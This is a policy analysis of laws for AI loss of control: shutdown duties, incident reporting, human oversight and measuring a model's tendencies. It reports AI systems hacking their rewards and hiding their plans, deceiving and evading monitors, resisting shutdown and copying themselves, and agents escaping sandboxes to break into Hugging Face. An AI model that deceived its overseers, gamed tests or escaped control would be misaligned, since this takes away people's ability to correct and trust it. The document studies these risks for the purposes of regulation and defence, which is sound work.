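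Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. A chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, also describes a system that was rewarded when its programs passed a set of tests. It looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them instead. If a regulator ordered a developer to train away a visible fault, the model might therefore learn to hide the fault better.

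In other cases the reward is sound, but the model learns a habit that fails elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to manage computer storage in a practice environment where every file is disposable. Deleting files to free space does no harm there, so a sound reward doesn't penalize it. In a hospital's network, the same habit would erase patient records, because the agent had no reason during training to learn to tell disposable files from valuable ones.

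An auditor may notice a badly specified objective by reading the scoring code and the instructions to human raters, and seeing that a model could pass without doing the work. If the objective was sound but the model learned it badly, those records will look fine, and the fault will appear only when the model is used in a situation unlike its training. Requiring developers to keep their reward definitions and show them to an inspector would therefore help with badly specified objectives but do little about badly learned ones.

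Neither fault can be read from the model's weights (its parameters). The reward is a program or a set of human judgements that the developer uses during training, and no copy of it remains in the model. The weights do contain what the model learned, but it is spread over billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal. Researchers can trace some of the computations inside a model, but not reliably enough to certify what goal it has. The same weights also behave differently under different instructions, so there may be no single goal to find. According to Song and colleagues, scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, and alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour. A law about goals would also have to concentrate on behaviour.

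### Measuring a tendency

The behavioural counterpart of a goal is a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. One clear success is enough to establish a capability, but a propensity is a frequency, and rare behaviour takes a great many trials to detect. Suppose a model conceals a mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that a test of 1,000 tasks shows no concealment at all is

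0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. If n independent trials show no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with that confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials are informative only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

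Song and colleagues also note that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of the experiment, and they call the science of measuring propensities nascent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The company accepts that each falls short. Fixed tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of, and monitoring detects a new fault only after the model has shown it. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved, or the auditor may not have thought of a way to provoke the bad behaviour.

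### A single score for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) attempts to use such measurements to forecast loss of control. It starts from theories in criminology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. It divides loss of control into three matching factors, breaks these into 13 aspects, and measures the aspects with 29 tasks.

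| Factor | Aspects | Tasks | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | 10 | Attach a threat to the model's survival to an option it has consistently chosen, and count how often it switches |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 | Have the model write code that exploits a software flaw, then run the code against the target |
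| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 | Ask the model to explain a suspicious action to a monitor, and count how often the monitor accepts a false story |

Every task gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. The researchers averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied the results:

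LoC = M × C × E,

where M is misaligned motive, C is capability and E is evasion. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12. The product is an index, not a probability. It treats all three factors as necessary, much as the four-condition account does, but it covers different ground. "Autonomy" here is the ability to work for long periods unaided, not the freedom that a customer grants. "Evasion" is a skill of the model, so the score leaves out how good the supervisors at a particular company are.

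To test whether the score predicted anything, the team built 20 scenarios in sealed computing environments, five in each of four domains: a model modifying itself, harming rival agents, pursuing a hidden objective, and colluding with other agents. Each scenario had 20 variants, for a total of 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can kill another agent's process and describe this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the dangerous act and the monitor, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

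Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 71 per cent (0.84 squared) of the variation between models' average failure rates. Each scenario also had a separate score, calculated from the three aspects most relevant to it. Across all pairs of model and scenario, the correlation between these scores and the failure rates was 0.57, so they account for only about a third of the variation in how often a given model fails in a given scenario.

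Overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, below the level that Huang and colleagues think might enable loss of control. Capability alone did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, mainly because they differed in evasion. Most models were good at recognising that someone was monitoring them (0.71 on average) but much less inclined to sabotage the monitor (0.21) or hide their abilities (0.18). In the Qwen family, letting a model reason at length before answering raised its motive score by 18 to 33 per cent.

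### What a regulator could do with the score

These results are a good reason not to judge models only by compute or capability, since two equally capable models can behave quite differently when given an incentive to misbehave. A regulator with few staff could also use the score to decide which models to examine first, but using it as a pass mark would be much riskier.

Thirteen models is a small sample, and five of them belong to the Qwen family, so they are not fully independent. Even with 13 independent cases, by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value between about 0.54 and 0.95. The failures are also simulated. The study usefully shows that simple tests can predict the results of more elaborate ones, but nobody has compared the score with what models later did in real use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed.

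Some of the scenarios measure obedience rather than a model's own goals. In one, the instructions tell the agent to keep a hidden copy of dangerous software before deleting the original. An agent that does so is at fault for carrying out a harmful order, but it is not pursuing a goal its operator never intended. In the motive tests, one of the two measures of curiosity is how often a model asks for clarification of an ambiguous request. Asking more often raises the risk score, though many users would want an agent to do so, particularly before it deletes something.

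The failure rates also depend on a single weak monitor, GPT-4.1. A stronger monitor would catch more of the dangerous acts and might change how the models rank. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, with more information and access to the computing environment in that role. If a model fooled it in both roles, the case would count as safe.

A developer could also train a model to lower its score. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples for each aspect of motive on which it scored badly. Its failure rate on the 400 cases fell from 0.32 to 0.25, with almost no loss of general ability. Warning the monitor about the model's most common methods of evasion brought the rate down to 0.22. This is encouraging because the failures themselves fell and the researchers had kept the training examples separate from the 400 cases. A company that needed a low score to release a product would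 have less reason to keep them separate. It could train directly on the 29 tasks and lower the score without making the model any safer.

### The goal its makers intended

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which, outside structured testing, a covered system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Such a scenario is a "covered incident", which the company would have to report within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Both the reporting duty and the Secretary's power depend on this definition, but the bill does not define "goal", "intended", "developer" or "operator".

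The first difficulty is that the word "or" in the definition is ambiguous. Suppose a customer sets up an agent to defraud pensioners, a goal the developer did not intend. If the definition covers any goal that at least one of them did not intend, every misuse of a model by a customer counts as loss of control. If it covers only goals that neither intended, it leaves out cases where a customer deliberately tells an agent to escape human control, although the bill separately lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident.

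Someone would then have to prove what the developer or operator intended. A company has no single mind, so an investigator would have to infer its intent from its reward definitions, training instructions and public descriptions of the model, and from the operator's instructions for the task. These may conflict, and none covers everything. Song and colleagues point out that even one person's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. If an operator tells an agent to cut the cloud bill and it deletes the backups, it has pursued the operator's goal in a way the operator would have forbidden. The company also holds most of the evidence, and after an accident it may prefer to describe its intentions broadly.

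A bug that makes a program crash or add up a column wrongly would not qualify, because the program is not pursuing anything. But flattery might, since a sycophantic model seeks approval in a way that its developer did not want. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day and flattered its user in one in a thousand, there would be 100,000 loss-of-control scenarios a day under a literal reading. A court would probably resist that reading, because the examples in the definition are much more serious. However, the bill introduces them with "including", which does not normally limit a definition to things of the same kind. The bill excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. This might cover a late report, but it would not narrow what counts as an incident.

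Those examples are better drafted than the definition itself. They include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. An investigator could establish each of these from computer logs without knowing the system's goal. But the current wording presents them as illustrations of pursuing an unintended goal, so a company's lawyers could argue that the government must still prove the goal. Making each act enough by itself to meet the definition would remove that argument. However, a list of acts would miss a system that did harm in a way the drafters had not foreseen, for example by persuading staff to grant it more and more access.

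The bill's exemption for testing is also unclear. Models often exploit flawed rewards during training, and the bill does not specify whether ordinary training counts as "structured testing". It leaves open what happens when a test affects outside systems. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident raised this question, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a sign of growing risk.

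### Deception and propensities in existing rules

Under California's SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The duty to report applies even if nobody is hurt. The law does not use the word "goal", and because this clause describes conduct, it is easier to apply than the federal definition. The clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, so it can still apply when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as programming skill.

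The clause is still open to dispute. A false entry in a log may be a deception or a mistake, and the difference seems to depend on something like the model's intention. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer does not count. The developer is also the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has little reason to find that it has. The state would not learn of the most worrying cases, because a developer can't report a deception it has not detected.

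The EU's Code of Practice lists a model's propensities, alongside its capabilities, among the sources of systemic risk. Its examples include misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and "lawlessness", meaning conduct without reasonable regard for legal duties. A company that signs the Code must consider these propensities when it analyses a risk such as loss of control. This duty is easier to enforce than a prohibition on bad goals would be, because a regulator would have to prove only that the company failed to look for such goals properly, not that the model has them.

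The Code gives less assurance in return, because it does not set a maximum rate of deception or name a standard test. Two companies can therefore assess the same propensity by different methods and both comply. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the Code and SB 53 and includes loss of control among its risks. Officials can use such documents to compare what a company promised with what it did. The law does not settle the scientific question of whether the promised tests can detect a bad propensity.

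### Publishing what a model is meant to do

If a legislature cannot dictate a model's goals, it can require the developer to write down the intended behaviour before release. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are voluntary documents of this kind. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses, which is much less informative. A reader cannot tell from "intended for programming" whether the model should stop when a user tells it to, or what it should do if it finds a password it was not meant to have.

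A published description of how a company intends its model to behave would solve part of the problem of proof in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the company could not easily redefine its intentions after an accident. Anyone with access to a public model could also test it in the situations the document describes and count how often it departs from the intended behavior. Testing models that a company uses only internally would still require an inspector.

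Developers would have good reason to write such a document vaguely. A statute could limit this by naming the situations the document must cover: an order to shut down, a conflict between the developer's rules and a customer's instructions, a chance to gain access that the task does not need, and a discovery that the model's earlier work was wrong. For each situation, the statute would require an answer clear enough for a tester to recognise a violation, but the legislature would not have to decide what the right answer is.

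Penalties for false statements could then make the document more reliable than advertising. SB 53 already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A similar rule for intended behaviour would work well against a company that claimed its model never disabled monitoring while its own tests showed otherwise, but it would be nearly useless against one that claimed only to "aim for" safe behaviour, and lawyers would soon recommend that wording. The rule could also discourage testing, because a company that runs no tests has no results to contradict its claims, so it would need to be paired with a duty to test. Strict liability would avoid the question of honesty, because a developer would pay for harm whatever it knew or intended.

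### Alignment tests before release

The law could require developers to run alignment tests and publish the results or, more strictly, forbid them to release a model unless it passed. A pass mark has all the problems of Huang and colleagues' score, and someone must also decide how much deception is acceptable. Requiring zero deception would be impractical because no feasible number of trials could confirm it.

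On 28 September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" the company had set for safety. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially in handling tasks without human help.

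The decision shows that a company can measure a propensity well enough to act on it within weeks, at some commercial cost. It also shows that a trait customers value, working without constant questions, can become dangerous when the agent takes on a larger task than it was given.

The case is less reassuring as a model for regulation. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard for passing them, and no law required either. Outsiders learned that the model had fallen short, but could not judge whether one that narrowly passed would be much better. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally, although Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. By the start of December, outside testers had examined a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator reviewing a successor in such a case would want to know whether the developer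 had removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it, as happened with the system that disguised its plans to cheat.

The existing and proposed definitions might well not have covered the episode. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing, and SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, which are the usual way for a company to look for it. These exemptions are sensible, because companies would probably test less thoroughly if they had to report every bad result as an incident. A better rule might require developers to send a regulator the results of all alignment tests on their largest models, good or bad, so that a failure would not create extra paperwork.

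Tests at release also come late, because by then a company may have used the model internally for months. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that AI cannot yet match their rigour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. By November OpenAI also listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment. A statute could require checks at these earlier points without adopting OpenAI's own standard for passing them, and OpenAI has proposed shared safety standards for the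 industry.

### Agents that obey the law

Another proposal would take part of the missing specification from existing law. Legal scholars have suggested that developers design AI agents to obey the law, even when their owners tell them not to. Song and colleagues list how to make autonomous systems follow the law among their research priorities. The proposal is attractive because legislatures have already written the rules in public, and courts have spent centuries settling what they mean. A law-following agent would also refuse to steal or commit sabotage for its owner, a case that a rule about intended goals handles badly.

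Laws are hard to turn into instructions for software because most legal duties fall on people and companies, and many offences depend on what the offender knew or meant. A designer could use SB 53's test of whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. The designer would still have to decide which country's law applies to an agent that works in several countries, and how the agent should act when lawyers disagree, since an agent that refused every doubtful task would be safe but nearly useless.

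Testers could measure obedience to the law by setting tasks where the quickest method is illegal. For example, they might put a competitor's customer list behind a weak password, ask an agent to find sales leads, and count how often it takes the list. This test has the same weaknesses as any other test of propensity. A model trained to obey the law might learn the wrong objective, which is to obey only while someone is watching.

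Some routes to loss of control may be legal. An agent that earns money honestly, rents servers under a valid contract and runs copies of itself on them may not break any existing law. A ban on unapproved copying would make those copies illegal. An agent designed to respect its operator's legal duties would then have to refuse to copy itself without approval, even if the operator had forgotten to block copying.

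## Duties to supervise and to shut down

A company that cannot determine its model's goals can still watch what the model does and stop it. Oversight, the fourth condition, depends partly on staff, records and equipment, which inspectors in other industries have examined for generations. It also depends on whether a particular person notices a problem and acts within the few minutes available, which is much harder to inspect.

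### What an inspector can check

Logs are the simplest item to check. An inspector can pick 50 agent sessions from the billing records and ask for the full log of each. If the company can produce only 47, its logging is incomplete, regardless of its policy.

The inspector can also check who is responsible for stopping a model. A name on an organisation chart is weak evidence, so the inspector can telephone that person at night to find out whether he or she answers, has the necessary passwords, and is allowed to stop the model without a director's permission.

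Monitoring coverage is the share of a company's AI activity that people or automated systems monitor. A company that runs 500,000 agent sessions a day and monitors 98 per cent of them leaves 10,000 unmonitored. Those could be the sessions with the widest access, so an inspector would want a separate figure for each type of work. The company's own figure also needs checking, since in 2026 outside testers found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring of its internal agents.

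Nobody can calculate coverage without knowing how many agents are running. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would help. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant or revoke their access.

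These checks reveal little about whether reviewers are paying attention. An approval log can show that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 14:03, but not whether they had read the request. An inspector can, however, test a stop mechanism by watching someone use it, which is one reason why more legislation covers shutdown than attention.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, no rule required developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervention, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill would create that duty for companies that sell access to the most expensive systems. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring each company to be able to:

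- stop the model running (in technical terms, stop "inference", the computation that produces its answers);
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how stopping inference differs from a shutdown. Perhaps a company that stops inference may leave the servers, stored memory and scheduled jobs in place, ready to resume within a minute, while a shutdown requires taking them all offline. The rules would have to define the difference, or a company could pause its model and report a shutdown.

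The power to suspend accounts extends beyond emergencies to any account that poses a risk of breaking a law or the product's terms of service. The bill clearly requires companies to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary names, but it is less clear whether they must do so when there is no emergency. An official might use that ambiguity to cut off a critic.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk, but could decide not to require them. A company could slow the model's output, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. If an agent began probing other firms' networks, for example, the company could cut off the agent's internet access without disrupting customers who use the model for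 translation. The bill also provides for standards on how to shut a system down, but they would be voluntary and due three months after the binding rules.

The Secretary would issue an emergency order through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would require a finding that a covered incident has occurred, but not a court's approval. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. Covered incidents include a model concealing its actions from a monitor, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone is hurt. Strong evidence that an incident is about to happen would not be enough. If a company's tests showed that a model it sells to the public could disable its monitor, the Secretary would have to wait until the model did so outside a test.

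A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data the system sends back), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the evidence lets investigators rerun the model later and stops a company from deleting embarrassing records, but the dangerous model still exists and someone has to guard it.

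The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. A fault that keeps a copy of the AI running may also hide it from telemetry, but an inspector at the data centre can see whether the machines are drawing power.

The company would have 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court, so a mistaken order could keep a product offline for a week or much longer.

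The federal government has already taken models off the market without such a law. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after it was withdrawn. The government had let a few approved organisations return to Mythos 5 the week before. By comparison, the bill would at least require a stated finding and allow an appeal.

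The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill will have a well-placed sponsor if he has to reintroduce it. In September the Senate blocked a Republican proposal with a similar aim, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, as Giella reports.

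### California's earlier attempt

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It passed both houses in August 2024 but did not become law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) |
|---|---|---|
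| When the duty applies | Before training begins | Once a company sells access to the system |
| What the developer must be able to stop | Training, the model, and all derivatives under its control | The running model, user access, particular accounts, the whole system |
| Who decides on a shutdown | The developer, under conditions it has written down | The developer, or the Secretary after an incident |
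| Essential services | The developer must take disruption into account | The Secretary must consider disruption when writing the rules |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Must be able to shut down a customer's resources | No separate duty |

SB 1047 was stronger on timing, because the federal bill does not cover a model that its developer is still training or using only for research. The California bill also required developers to appoint senior staff to oversee compliance and to write a protocol describing in detail the conditions under which they would shut a model down. An auditor could have checked afterwards whether those conditions had arisen and what the company did. But the state had no emergency power of its own, so its attorney general would have had to go to court for an injunction, which is slow if a model is already spreading.

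Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned of "a false sense of security", because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection concerned which models the bill covered, so extending it to more models could have met the objection without changing the shutdown duty.

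Legislators asked for less in a later bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes committee amendments under which developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but would not have to be able to do so. A company with no way to shut down its model could have complied by disclosing that, though few would have wanted to.

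### What a shutdown drill would measure

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require shutdown rehearsals, though the Secretary might be able to require them by rule. Without a rehearsal, the first full test of the shutdown mechanism would come in an emergency. A rehearsal could measure how long it takes to stop the system and what share of running copies the shutdown reaches.

Stopping time should be measured from the instruction to stop until the last copy stops. If a company runs 100,000 agents and each acts every ten seconds, they take 600,000 actions in each minute of delay. The average stopping time would be misleading, because a few copies that keep running for an hour may do most of the damage.

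The share of copies reached is harder to establish, because a company can count only the copies it knows about. If its inventory lists 40,000 copies and all of them stop, it will report complete success even if another 400 are running on a forgotten cluster. An inspector could estimate the share by secretly starting copies through ordinary customer accounts and several cloud providers, then counting how many survive the shutdown. If 97 of 100 planted copies stopped, the true share for copies of that kind would probably be between about 91 and 99 per cent, which could leave as many as several thousand of the 40,000 running.

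A drill could also record whether customers received a warning, whether backup systems started, and how long a safe restart took. Stopping the whole service for a test would be expensive, so a company might shut down one region at a time. But regional tests would reveal little about the central systems that all regions share, so a regulator might reasonably want a full drill before a model goes on sale, when no customers would be affected.

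Stopping the machines may take less time than detecting the problem or deciding what to do. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident. If the company used all 15, the government took two more days to reach a finding, and the shutdown took an hour, the whole process would last 17 days and one hour. The federal order is therefore a backstop for when a company refuses or fails to act, and in a fast emergency the response depends almost entirely on the company's own staff.

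### The European rule on human oversight

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that those staff can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as recruitment, policing and running critical infrastructure, and safety functions in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

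The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them in or specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. They must enable the people in charge to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". For some machines, cutting the power is not enough to do this. A lift, for example, could stop between floors and trap its passengers.

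Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The law goes further for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a result until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this check if it is judged disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a mistaken identification can do the most harm.

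An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it but cannot see whether a reviewer is aware of automation bias, and a reviewer who is aware of it may still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. The Act also gives no numerical measure of "effectively". The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, devotes more than 30 pages to this one article.

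None of this binds anyone yet, because the EU has postponed the duty to supervise until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Even then, the listed uses will not include AI research, which is an important setting for loss of control. Article 14 will cover software that ranks job applicants, but it will not cover a laboratory's agent merely because the agent helps to train the next model.

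### Whether supervisors notice

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the dangerous one, comes close to the situation these laws have in mind. An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer, as the EU does for biometric identification. If the two worked independently and each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, the chance that at least one of them would catch a given command is

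1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25.

It would take 16 such reviewers to reach 90 per cent. Real reviewers would do worse than calculated, because they see the same screen, get tired at the same time, and may each assume that the others are checking.

Adding a human reviewer to an automated check may improve it only slightly. The classifier that Anthropic compared with its testers would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. If a human reviewer independently caught 13.6 per cent of the rest, the total would rise only to about 90.5 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at the few cases where the classifier was uncertain might contribute more, because they would have time to read them.

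These figures may not hold for every kind of supervisor. A trained operator who makes three decisions in a shift will presumably do better than someone who approves hundreds, just as users of the same agent seem to read whole plans more carefully than single steps.

A regulator could test a particular company's supervisors by planting errors in the work they review, then measuring how many they catch and how quickly they respond. The test needs enough errors to be informative. If supervisors catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent.

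The planted errors must also be rare, because reviewers who expect an error in one of every 20 requests will look harder than usual. If one request in 1,000 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 200 requests a day would need 500 working days to receive 100 planted errors, while a team of 25 would need 20 days. Measuring attention within a normal inspection is therefore practical for a large company but nearly impossible for a small one.

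### Does human oversight give false comfort?

Some critics warn that people expect too much of human supervisors. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes one who complains that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking the system. The critic adds that human judgement is not always good, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on a safeguard for which there is "no evidence that it actually works".

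That last claim is too strong, because a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands is a poor safeguard but still has some effect. The worry about false comfort remains, since a weak safeguard can change how people behave. Suppose a company adds such a reviewer and, feeling safer, lets its agents do more. Because 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands still get through, an increase in activity of about 16 per cent (1 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.16) cancels the benefit, and any larger increase leaves the company worse off than with no reviewer.

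Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it presents human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its drafters also included an explicit warning about over-reliance, so they plainly did not assume that having a person present would be enough. Having nobody in charge also has a drawback, because software monitors only look for problems that their designers thought of, while a person may question other unexpected behaviour, such as an agent reading the payroll.

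These replies justify keeping a human supervisor, but not giving a company legal credit merely for employing one. A statute could instead base the credit on the share of planted errors that supervisors catch. A company with a low score would then have a reason to reduce the number of approvals, improve its screens or narrow its agents' permissions before an accident.

### The limits of a shutdown duty

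A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. Once it publishes the weights and thousands of people download them, an order to the developer cannot stop those copies. SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting "full shutdown" to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act has no such wording. If a company sold access to a model and also published its weights, it could not literally comply with a duty to "shut down such technology", and a court would probably read the duty as covering the company's own service. The Secretary must take account of how developers release weights when updating the bill's definitions, but new definitions would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

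SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down a big customer's resources, whoever had made the model. It defined a cluster as machines with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, at 989 trillion operations a second each. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the clause would not have covered most people who host a published model.

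Stopping a model can also do harm. If a hospital group uses one to assign beds and ambulances, a shutdown could endanger patients within hours. Both bills mention disruption to critical infrastructure, and the federal one suggests moving operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. However, an earlier version may share the fault that caused the emergency, and a written procedure that nobody has practised for a year may fail. The hospital has to keep its own fallback ready, but the AI Kill Switch Act places its duties on the company that supplies the model. Without good fallbacks, officials will hesitate to order a shutdown, and the company will know that. Graduated measures make the power more credible because a Secretary can slow a system down with tolerable disruption.

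The last limit is that a capable system may resist shutdown. In the statement from Lieu's office, a supporter of the bill from the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Staged tests are weak evidence about ordinary use, particularly when researchers have told a model to pursue its goal above all else. But an ordinary shutdown drill assumes that the system will cooperate, which a law meant for the worst case cannot do.

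Bill Gates said that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, and that policymakers should require monitoring rather than shutdown switches, according to Giella. He is right that a switch is useless until somebody knows there is a reason to press it. But if he is also right that AI systems cannot yet prevent a shutdown, that is a reason to build switches now, while they can be expected to work. Developers could put the shutdown controls on separate accounts that no AI agent can use and keep a way to cut the power by hand, and an inspector could check both.

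These precautions cover only the machines a company knows about. If a copy of the AI escapes and runs on rented servers under a false name, the company's shutdown switch will not stop it, and the people who might still find it must first learn that it has escaped.

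## Incident reports and the July 2026 case

If a copy of an AI system escapes, officials will usually depend on its developer to tell them. SB 53 and the bills before Congress therefore require developers to report certain events. Lawmakers can define an event more easily than a risk, because a risk is an estimate of what may happen, and honest experts may disagree about whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. An event has a date and usually leaves a record. An inspector doesn't have to predict anything to establish that an agent logged in to a particular server.

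Drafters still have to choose which events must be reported. If a rule covers only events that cause a death, it is clear when it applies, but the regulator hears nothing until somebody has died. If it covers any unexpected behaviour, the regulator has to pick out the early warnings from thousands of trivial reports. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses, which harm nobody, because the same fault may cause a crash next time. Most AI laws and bills don't yet treat near misses this way. OpenAI had a serious near miss in July 2026.

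### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from attacking computers, as capability testers often do, and ran the agents in isolated environments (sandboxes). The agents found a way out to the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

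| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal service, then used it to reach the internet | One team noticed both at about the end of this period |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over that service | A security alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
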